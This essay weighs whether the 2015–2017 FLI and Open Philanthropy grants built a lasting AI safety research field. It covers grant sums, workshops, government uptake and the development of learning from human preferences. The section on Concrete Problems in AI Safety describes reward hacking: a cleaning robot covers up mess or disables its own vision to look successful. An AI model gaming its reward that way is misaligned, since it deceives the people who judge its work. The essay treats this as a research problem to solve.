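# Did the 2015–2017 Seed Funding for AI Safety Research Build a Lasting Field?

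## The early grants, and what would count as a lasting field

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, for instance by pursuing a goal that their designers specified badly. Until the mid-2010s it had very little money. Two funders changed that between 2015 and 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, ran a grant competition with money from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving, added money to FLI's competition and then made larger grants of its own. Whether these early grants built a lasting field depends a good deal on which grants one counts and what "lasting" means.

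### The field in 2014

In 2014 two organisations did almost all AI safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, worked on mathematical theory about how a highly reliable AI system would have to reason. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, home to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, focused mostly on long-range strategy. Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), a year-by-year tally, puts their combined spending in 2014 at $1.75 million. Open Philanthropy's early survey of the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives a roughly similar figure of about $1 million a year for each.

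Both institutes also worked well apart from the people building AI. MIRI put little weight on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, which trains large neural networks on data. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, still found little overlap between the staff of such organisations and people with substantial experience of mainstream AI research in his 2016 case for funding the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

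In September 2016, sixteen years after its founding, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest it had received. Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about MIRI's research but made the grant partly because so few people or organisations worked on AI safety full time.

### What the funders paid for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the first grant round. Elon Musk pledged $10 million in January 2015, FLI invited proposals, and nearly 300 applicants responded. On 1 July 2015, Max Tegmark (2015) named 37 teams in *And the winners are…* that were to share about $7 million over three years. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this because Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million and good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. The figure in the title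 of FLI's press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, is higher because it includes a further $4 million from Musk that FLI kept back for later.

One award of $1.5 million, to Bostrom for a strategy centre, took more than a fifth of the round. Most of the rest went out in small grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) expresses some surprise that many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The topics varied so widely that counting all 37 grants as AI safety research requires a broad definition. Some teams worked on how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them; others studied legal liability for autonomous agents, human control of weapons, or the economic effects of automation.

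Open Philanthropy's own grants were fewer and mostly much bigger. In August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) at Berkeley announced its founding grant, which was nearly as large as the whole FLI round. Its leader, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy turned to established machine learning groups, which the FLI round had reached less. Open Philanthropy itself judged that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the FLI projects. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave Mila, the Montreal deep learning institute, $1.6 million for Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. It also backed Percy Liang at Stanford, and Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley.

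The older institutes got more as well. FHI received nearly $2 million through Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). MIRI's support rose from $500,000 for a year to $1.25 million a year under Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The main grants, in order, were these:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
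| FLI's 2015 round | July 2015 | $6.5–7 million | 37 projects, for up to three years; includes $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (Russell) | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, over five years |
| MIRI | September 2016 | $500,000 | One year's support |
| FHI | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | General support over three years, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
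| Mila | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | Safety research over four years |
| Stanford (Liang) | July 2017 | $1,337,600 | Safety research over four years |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| UC Berkeley (Levine and Dragan) | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | Safety research over four years |

This list omits some smaller grants that Open Philanthropy made in the same years, so any total from it is a minimum. Russell, MIRI and Bostrom's institute all received money from both funders, which makes it hard to credit either one separately.

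### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory less than two years old, received more than four times what FLI gave to all 37 of its projects combined. The grants on the list total about $54 million, or roughly $24 million without OpenAI's.

The grant also had a different purpose from the rest. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI, and it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, above all from a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It had field-building reasons too, since a leading laboratory that took safety seriously might make the subject respectable and give researchers somewhere to work. But the grant is worth judging separately, because a verdict on the full $54 million depends largely on whether a board seat steered a company well, and people disagree sharply about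 that. The other $24 million can be judged by whether grants to academics and non-profits produced researchers.

### What the yearly totals can and cannot tell

Farquhar's tally rises from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. He published it in February 2017. The OpenAI grant came a month later and, at $10 million a year, was nearly as large as his forecast for the entire field.

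He counted only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and left out mainstream computer science that might turn out to be relevant, such as software verification. His figures for companies are rough. He estimated from conversations how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed each researcher cost $300,000 a year, so when somebody moved from a non-profit to a company, measured spending jumped even if the amount of research stayed the same.

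Grant money takes months to get through a university, and Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent of their awards in 2016. On that assumption, FLI's project money played no part in the field's near-doubling in 2015, which he attributed mostly to growth at MIRI and the first safety researchers in industry. In 2016, 37 per cent of the $6.5 million round would be about $2.4 million, enough to cover most of that year's $3.28 million rise. So the field was already growing, from a tiny base, before grantees spent any of the money, and the grants then supplied much of the next year's growth. The spending schedule is an estimate, though, and an announcement can draw people in before any money arrives.

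### Four tests of a lasting field

It is fair to judge the early grants by whether they built a field, because the funders chose that goal. One of Open Philanthropy's three goals for the Stanford grant was "further establishing AI safety research as a field". For the Berkeley centre, it cited its impression that new academic centres are a very common part of successful attempts to build fields. Spending that tries to enlarge a research community, as well as buy particular results, is usually called field-building.

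A field here means a group of researchers who have shared problems, venues, training routes and jobs, and who can recruit new members. The two institutes of 2014 had shared problems and a few jobs, but little else on that list. A field is lasting if it continues after the first grants end and no longer depends on the first funders. FLI's projects were due to finish by about 2018, and the longest of Open Philanthropy's grants by the end of 2021. Growth before then is weak evidence of a lasting field because the original grants were still running. Four tests follow from this definition.

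For the field to last, people have to stay in it, and the students may be better to track than the professors named on the grants. Liang planned to give about 20 per cent of his research time to the Stanford project, alongside about three graduate students. Open Philanthropy describes the same arrangement for Levine and Dragan, with four students between them and the stated aim of a pipeline for young researchers. If a professor returns to other topics but the students make careers in safety, the grant did what its funder wanted. A student who goes to an AI company counts as staying only if the job there is safety work.

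For the field to count as lasting, its groups or their offshoots have to survive. Offshoots count because a university can close a centre for reasons unrelated to its research, while the people who worked there carry on under another name. A group that still exists but no longer does safety research should not count.

To count as lasting, the field must grow in research and recruitment, and whether it did depends on how the field is defined. Farquhar's narrow definition gives a very small field in 2014 and fast growth afterwards. A definition broad enough to cover everything FLI funded would also include much earlier work on verification, machine ethics and autonomous weapons, so the field would start out much larger. Either definition works as long as the same one is used for every year.

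A lasting field needs support from beyond its first funders, and a field can look healthy without it. When the Berkeley centre's founding grant was running out, the next one, recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, was for $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the original. Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, so the centre survived and grew on money from the same source. Open Philanthropy recognised the problem early, writing in its explanation of the OpenAI grant that it was often hesitant to provide too much of any organisation's funding and was less comfortable about its share at its other AI safety grantees. Later that year it planned to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Government grants, university posts, new donors and company salaries would all be evidence of independence, although a company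 can redirect its safety staff more easily than a university can redirect a tenured professor.

### Lasting, caused, or sped up

If AI safety research passes all four tests, the field has lasted, but it might have done so without the early grants. To credit the grants, one needs to know what would have happened if nobody had made them.

The funders raised this difficulty themselves. Open Philanthropy thought it "relatively likely" that some of the projects in FLI's round would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would. By April 2017 it had also grown more worried about relabelling, where researchers describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety to get a grant. Relabelling makes the field look larger while the money lasts and then makes it seem to shrink, even though the researchers' work never changed. For the same reason, the nearly 300 applications to FLI could reflect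 either pent-up interest in the subject or a large number of computer scientists who could present their existing plans as AI safety.

The grants may have sped up a field that would have developed without them, which falls between causing the field and making no difference to it. The speed-up is the number of years gained. For example, if the field reached a certain size in 2020 and would otherwise have reached it in 2023, the speed-up is three years.

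How much a speed-up still matters today depends on what drives the field's growth. Suppose each generation of researchers trains the next, and the field doubles every year, roughly as Farquhar's totals did from 2014 to 2016. Then a lead of *s* years makes the field 2^*s* times as large as it would otherwise have been, for as long as the doubling continues. A two-year lead, for example, makes it four times as large. If the field's size instead depends on how many safety researchers AI companies want to hire, the lead shrinks as company demand takes over, and it may eventually make no difference to the number of researchers.

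The grants could have been worth the money even if the field would eventually have caught up without them, as long as the head start covered important years. Karnofsky's 2016 argument rested on this sort of urgency. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution, at 10 per cent or more within twenty years. On that timetable, having trained people a few years earlier is valuable.

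There are three competing views of what the early grants did. The first is that they started the field by drawing academics and students to problems that hardly anyone was paid to study. The second is that progress in deep learning, and the company hiring that came with it, would have produced much the same field anyway. The third is that the money achieved little or did harm, a criticism that applies most strongly to the OpenAI grant. Benjamin Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI's existence was diverting attention and resources from groups such as MIRI and FHI.

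## The case that the grants started the field

People who credit the early grants with starting the field usually begin with a conference FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, six months before it awarded any money. About 80 people attended, including leading AI researchers, company heads and members of the few organisations then studying long-term risk. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research on it. Musk announced his $10 million at the close of the conference. That July, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that by his count fewer than five people had been working full time a year earlier on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers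 intend. He expected some people to look back on Puerto Rico as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment".

The funders made a similar claim for the grants themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why the funder joined the round, describes this as the first set of grant opportunities explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy saw an unusual chance to help build a field at an early stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* still lists the round as the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial.

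Alexander Berger (2025), by then in charge of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Karnofsky's 2016 warning about transformative AI and "our associated investments in field-building" looked "very prescient in hindsight". Berger and Oehlsen explained in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that early on, few other philanthropists were involved and nobody knew which policies would help, so Open Philanthropy backed academic research, new institutions and training for people who might work on AI safety.

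Calling the grants "prescient" credits the funders with foreseeing the field's growth, which might have happened without them. To show that the grants started the field, one must also explain how a few million dollars could change what AI researchers chose to work on.

### How money could make a subject respectable

The best such account is about legitimacy. In 2013 a student who feared that AI might cause human extinction began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors. In *Diary of a Doomer* he remembers other researchers openly mocking him and calling him crazy. Bengio became a prominent advocate for addressing these risks years later, but at the time he blamed such worries on people reading too much science fiction. He also sent the group an article criticising FLI's open letter. In such a setting, a student who wants a supervisor, a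 publication and eventually a job has good reason to keep quiet. Many more people may have been interested in safety than were willing to work on it openly.

The grants could have made it easier for researchers to be open about their interest in AI safety. A researcher who wins a competition judged by experts can tell a head of department that the subject has funding and passed review. Some of FLI's winners hardly needed that protection. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the leading scientific society in the subject, and Francesca Rossi was president of IJCAI, a major international AI conference. But a student working for either of them could no longer be dismissed as a crank. Students write papers, and organisers set up workshops where those papers can appear. A later funder or company that wants safety researchers can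 then hire people who have already published. Each step makes the next one easier, so a small sum at the start could have effects out of proportion to its size.

On this view, the grants moved researchers from agreeing with an open letter to committing to research, and researchers were eager to make that commitment. Signing a letter takes a minute, but writing a proposal takes weeks, and a funded project can occupy part of a laboratory for three years. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that the roughly 300 applications requested about $100 million in total, some fifteen times what the round could pay. Reviewers invited only about the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals.

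After reading the applications, Open Philanthropy thought them strong overall but found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than it had expected from FLI's polling of the reviewers. Some proposals from leading institutions that it considered strong dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy praised the review panel, but its advisers heard that some applicants were worried about who sat on it.

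The timing also weakens the case, because the consensus of January 2015 came before Musk's money and prompted it. In FLI's announcement of the awards, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) wrote that seeing so many AI researchers agree had moved Musk to fund the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, a write-up of a $100,000 grant in 2016, similarly credited FLI with bringing "attention and credibility" to AI risk, mostly through the Puerto Rico conference, which seemed to make prominent people take the issue more seriously. FLI expected its next such conference to cost at least $150,000, or a little over 2 per cent of the cost of the grant round. If the Puerto Rico conference supplied the legitimacy, it did so at a low cost, and most of the money paid for something else.

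The student in Montreal credits Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with opening the debate, rather than the conference or the grants. The book describes how machines might become far more intelligent than people and then wipe them out. He thinks AI researchers engaged with the subject only because press coverage of the book annoyed them into arguing back in public. Soares also begins his account with the book. In an email to Bengio's group during the quarrel over the open letter, the student was already describing the study of advanced AI's risks as "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". FLI's grantees must have published little or nothing by then.

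These points narrow the legitimacy argument without refuting it. The book and the conference made the subject acceptable to discuss, so the grants deserve credit only for what came from paying people to work on it. Bengio's path is at least consistent with such an effect, since he accepted Open Philanthropy's money for safety research about two and a half years after the open letter.

### What the grantees said

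The grantees' best-known praise for the round dates from the day FLI announced it, before any of them had spent the money. Rossi told FLI that the programme "fills a gap in the overall scenario of international funding programs". Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a past president of AAAI, welcomed the chance to make AI robots more transparent. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who helped to found FLI, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where steering begins to matter once the rocket picks up speed. Rossi's remark is useful evidence because she was describing the funding available to her and her colleagues. Tallinn's is an argument for doing the research, and its strength doesn't depend on whether the grants succeeded.

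Later testimony is much harder to find. Stuart Russell, AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace and FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna would be the obvious witnesses, but none has publicly credited the grants in a prominent retrospective.

Dietterich's case is the best documented. He told FLI in 2015 that his grant "will launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning things that an AI system's designers never anticipated. He planned to build learning algorithms that detect when an input is unlike anything in their training and then act cautiously, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. In a statement from Oregon State University, where he taught, he welcomed Musk's money as help for "important and needed efforts". Four years later, in an interview with Neumann (2019) in *AI Profiles*, he was asked for his most interesting current project. He chose how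 a machine learning system can model its own competence, which he tied to safety and to "unknown unknowns". So he was still pursuing a line of work that FLI had funded after a three-year grant would have ended.

But Dietterich did not mention the grant in that interview, and his interest in AI safety predated it. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records him discussing ways to improve AI safety research eight months before the Puerto Rico conference. (GiveWell is the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.) The grant may still have let him start research sooner or do more of it.

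### Papers, workshops and a reading list

In April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy itself made the most careful attempt to trace the round's wider effects. It believed the round had prompted researchers in neighbouring areas to consider what they might do on safety, made such work seem more legitimate and necessary, and opened new lines of research. It was uncertain how large these benefits were, and it qualified nearly all the examples it gave.

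Two of them are counts that FLI supplied: 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had "organized and/or participated in". Open Philanthropy used these as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered the ideas, but they are very rough. Forty-three papers across 37 projects is little more than one each, which is respectable for eighteen months but not a large number, and any paper that came out of relabelling added nothing to the field. The workshop count can include events that grantees only attended, which is little evidence that the field gained new venues, since academics attend workshops whatever they work on.

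One workshop deserves more weight than the other 86. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher, ran it with support from the grant at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2016. In his call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that performed well in the past will keep doing so on new and possibly hostile inputs. His examples were autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants. A machine learning researcher could submit a paper on that question without taking any view on superintelligence, which is roughly what one would hope to see if the legitimacy argument is right.

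The workshop ran again later in 2016 at NIPS, another leading machine learning conference. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* records 29 papers there and lists Percy Liang among Steinhardt's co-organisers, the year before Open Philanthropy funded Liang's own safety project. (CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, co-sponsored the workshop.) ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* records another edition in 2017. The grant supported the first workshop, which Open Philanthropy thought "beneficial for field building", and the later ones continued under its name, so the causal link is documented at least at the start. Steinhardt might have managed without the money, though, because a workshop inside a large conference needs far less of it than a research project.

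Other venues are weaker evidence that the grants started the field. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) counted around 100 people at a safety workshop held at a third machine learning conference. That shows the subject had an audience four years after the first awards, but the workshop's only link to the grants is that it came after them. Toby Walsh organised the first international workshop on AI, ethics and society for AAAI's conference in January 2015, the same month as the Puerto Rico conference. He must have planned it in 2014, before FLI had Musk's money to give away.

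*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), part of the field's early reading list, set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems, such as how to stop a system causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal. Three of its six authors also had ties to the FLI grants. Dario Amodei, who now leads the AI company Anthropic, had sat on the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. Paul Christiano led an FLI-funded project on learning human values, and Steinhardt ran the workshop.

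The overlap shows that the people in a very small community knew one another, but not that the grants produced the paper or which of those people needed the money. Open Philanthropy thought it possible that the grants had strengthened Amodei's engagement with AI safety, though it had little confidence in this. Amodei was on the panel because he already knew the subject well enough to judge proposals. His influence on the grants is easier to show than their influence on him, since 10 of the 11 proposals he argued for in the first round went through and four won grants. Four of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, so AI laboratories were already paying people who thought about safety. The paper's opening sentence also gives the rival explanation, that "rapid progress in machine learning and artificial intelligence" brought the new attention to AI's impact.

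### Government money

If the grants led public agencies to fund AI safety research, a few million private dollars would have influenced how a much larger budget was spent. Open Philanthropy named two possible examples, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

The better one is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic computer science in the United States. In August 2015 NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, including how to ensure a system's behaviour after deployment and how to modify it when it misbehaves. Open Philanthropy traced some of this language to Russell. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell had argued for wording similar to FLI's call for proposals. NSF's letter lists Munoz-Avila as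 one of its two contacts, and Soares had mentioned in July that talks with NSF were under way. The people involved at each step are known, and the order of events is consistent with FLI having influenced NSF.

This chain starts with the open letter rather than the grants, though, and Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know whether the grant round had influenced Munoz-Avila's approach. FLI's call provided a model for NSF's wording, but it could have done so with very little money behind it. NSF published its invitation eight weeks after FLI named its winners, before most of the projects had started. The opportunity was also modest, since NSF described the invitation as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and applicants would compete with everybody else for the existing budget. The invitation also made Rossi's funding gap look a little narrower, because it placed these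 topics within the scope of a programme NSF already ran. NSF might have funded research on self-diagnosing systems, which is close to what Dietterich proposed to FLI, but probably not research on superintelligence.

The episode persuaded Open Philanthropy that academics such as Russell had somewhat more potential influence over what government agencies ask for than it had expected. That is a reason to fund well-placed academics, and Open Philanthropy had funded Russell's centre at Berkeley about eight months before it wrote this.

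The other candidate is the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, which aimed to build AI systems that can explain their decisions to users. Open Philanthropy thought that the programme "may be related to the interest and press around the RFP", the request for proposals that opened FLI's round, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. Conn notes that Richard Mallah of FLI took part in a DARPA conference in September 2015. FLI had also funded Veloso to work on AI systems that explain themselves.

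DARPA had enough reason of its own to start its explainable AI programme without prompting from FLI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a machine's recommendations to report, and an operator who must judge when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. The new machine learning methods performed well but were opaque, which was a problem for an organisation planning to use them. No document or witness links the programme to the grants, so it should not count towards their achievements at all.

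The last indirect effect Open Philanthropy listed was a change in press coverage. It had the impression that articles about AI risk had become somewhat more accurate and sympathetic, but it did not know how large the shift was or how much the round had contributed.

### Judging one's own grants

One objection to much of this evidence is that the funders were evaluating their own grants. The April 2017 assessment rests largely on the impressions of two people, Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel. Dewey had helped FLI administer the round before Open Philanthropy hired him. Lempel had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for the round and had helped design some of the budgets. FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. The assessment mostly avoids naming projects, to spare grantees embarrassment, so outsiders cannot check its judgements against the work. Steinhardt, whose workshop is the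 assessment's clearest success, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The funders and applicants had close ties from the start. In 2015 Open Philanthropy disclosed that one applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser, and that five applicants had past or present ties to FHI, where one of its analysts was a research associate. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy also recognized that FLI had mixed incentives, because FLI was asking it for money while advising it on the quality of the proposals. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for its disclosures, but friends of an applicant are still not independent reviewers.

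Still, Open Philanthropy was more critical of its own role than people trying to flatter themselves usually are. In its update, it judged that the round would have gone ahead without its money, so the marginal effect of that money on the wider benefits was "probably relatively small". Lempel thought the results justified the $1,186,000 but was less sure that they justified the substantial time he had spent. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that some of the projects might well have gone ahead without the round.

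The "relatively small" verdict applies only to Open Philanthropy's top-up, which was less than a fifth of the round, and only to diffuse benefits such as legitimacy and exposure. It does not cover Musk's $6 million, without which there would have been no round to top up. It also does not cover the Berkeley centre or the 2017 grants, where Open Philanthropy was the lead funder and could not point to another funder who would have paid.

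In a later appeal to other donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy listed examples of what philanthropy had achieved in ten years of its grantmaking, but left out the 2015 FLI round. The examples include Liang's test of AI systems' hacking ability, a research group founded in 2022, a mentoring programme whose graduates mostly go on to work in safety, and online courses with more than 4,500 students. The omission counts only slightly against the round, because recent results that a donor can look up suit such an appeal better, and "made the subject respectable" is hard to put in a list.

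## The case that the field would have arisen anyway

The main rival explanation gives the credit to deep learning and the companies that sold it. The argument has four steps:

1. Deep learning was advancing by 2015 for reasons unrelated to the grants.
2. More capable AI systems go wrong in ways that developers must fix before they can sell them.
3. AI companies had the money to hire people for this work and a commercial motive to do so.
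4. A field of AI safety research would therefore have formed at roughly the same time without the grants.

This case depends heavily on companies building the field at "roughly the same time" without the grants. If they would have built it only years later, the grants still sped up its development.

### Who holds this view

Few people have made the whole argument, and nobody prominent seems to have applied it to the early grants. It is mostly implied by a more general optimism that AI developers will fix safety problems as they run into them. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports on conversations with five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI. Adam Gleave came closest to the whole argument. He expected that many commercially valuable uses of AI would "require solving some of these problems", and that hundreds of times more people would work on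 them nearer the time. Rohin Shah's main reason for optimism was that people would probably correct faults as they appeared. In *AN 80: Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, a summary of four of the conversations, Shah added that the existing machine learning community would try to fix the problem once there was more evidence of it.

These were forecasts about whether AI would turn out safe, and none mentioned the grants. Gleave also doubted that AI researchers would put much effort into reliability until they faced "really strong external or commercial pressures". He saw value in laying the field's foundations before many others joined, which is close to an argument for early funding. At the time, Shah was a doctoral student at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch.

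*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point to funders more directly, arguing that if a company would have dealt with a problem out of commercial interest, outside money for the same work may only replace the company's effort. The post exempts research that companies have little reason to do, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment outright or methods for verifying treaties. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) argues more loosely that one "cannot separate" interest in funding AI safety from AI progress.

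### Deep learning did not need the grants

The first step of the argument, that AI progress did not depend on the safety grants, is the easiest to accept. When Amodei and colleagues listed recent advances in 2016, they named computer vision, video games, self-driving vehicles and the board game Go. University and company laboratories had produced all of these without any money from AI safety funders. The one grant that may have affected AI progress is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, most of whose work went into making AI more capable. If it did, it would have sped deep learning up.

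Earlier calls for safety research had had little effect. Amodei and colleagues cited one, more than twenty years old, that asked researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm people. It concerned an older style of AI, in which programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The call may have failed to found a field because the systems of the time were too weak for anyone to worry about, or because nobody offered researchers a grant programme on the subject.

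### Safety problems as engineering problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the best early evidence that ordinary progress in AI would have pushed researchers towards safety. Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or switches off its own vision.
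- **Scalable oversight.** It has to decide which stray objects are rubbish, but people can check its decisions only now and then.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

A manufacturer would want to fix every problem described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." Amodei and colleagues thought it unnecessary, and often unhelpful, to bring in superintelligence, and they expected the problems to grow as AI systems gained autonomy and worked in more complicated settings. They found a sizeable body of earlier research on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking. They suggested this was because a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its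 reward dangerously. By that reasoning, better systems would eventually have led researchers to study these problems, whoever funded the work.

The list was also still in use eight years later. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, used it to introduce AI safety, then turned to a newer list that also covers monitoring and the wider setting in which people use a system.

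But the paper is poor evidence for the commercial part of the argument. None of the Google Brain and OpenAI researchers who wrote it was fixing a product. Christiano's FLI grant paid for most of his work on it, and he did only a minority of that work as a contractor, including at OpenAI. Parts of the paper grew out of informal essays by Christiano and a co-author, and the acknowledgements thank Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy for discussions. The companies provided salaries and a supportive workplace, but much of the interest in the subject came from the researchers and their circle.

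### Learning from human preferences

A year later, some of the same people produced the technique that best supports the "anyway" argument. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. That works well for a video game, which keeps score. But nobody knows how to write down a score for scrambling an egg properly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by having the system learn the score from people. The method repeats four steps:

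1. The system tries things out, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip, or calls it a tie.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
4. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are *a* and *b*, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The gap between two chess players' ratings is turned into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made.

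With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, without access to the true score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, though nobody had known how to specify a backflip as a reward. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons on a video game would cost only about $36 at the American minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they gave all of it at the start, the system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to very long rallies.

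Academics had been working towards this for years. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of research going back to 2011 and wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with much simpler tasks. The main advance in 2017 was to make the idea work with modern deep learning, which somebody else could well have done.

It is harder to argue that somebody would have done this work on learning from human preferences in 2017 for commercial reasons. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and neither had a product that depended on the technique. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives a practical motive, that a good reward is hard to write for many useful tasks, but it also cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* on the danger of AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. Paul Christiano, the lead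 author, recalls that most machine learning researchers he had spoken to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted the basic method working so that he could move on to more ambitious ones, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

The commercial use came five years later. By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. Predicting text is a different task from doing what a customer asks, and GPT-3 often invented facts, ignored instructions or produced offensive text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own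 answers. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Its output was slightly less toxic than GPT-3's but no less biased.

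This is a very clear case of a safety technique that improved a product. The test questions came from OpenAI's customers, and a company that could get better results from a model a hundredth of the size had a strong reason to pay for such research. However, the work was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and Christiano was one of its main authors. Commercial demand explains why OpenAI adopted the method at scale, but the people who developed it had started years earlier for other reasons.

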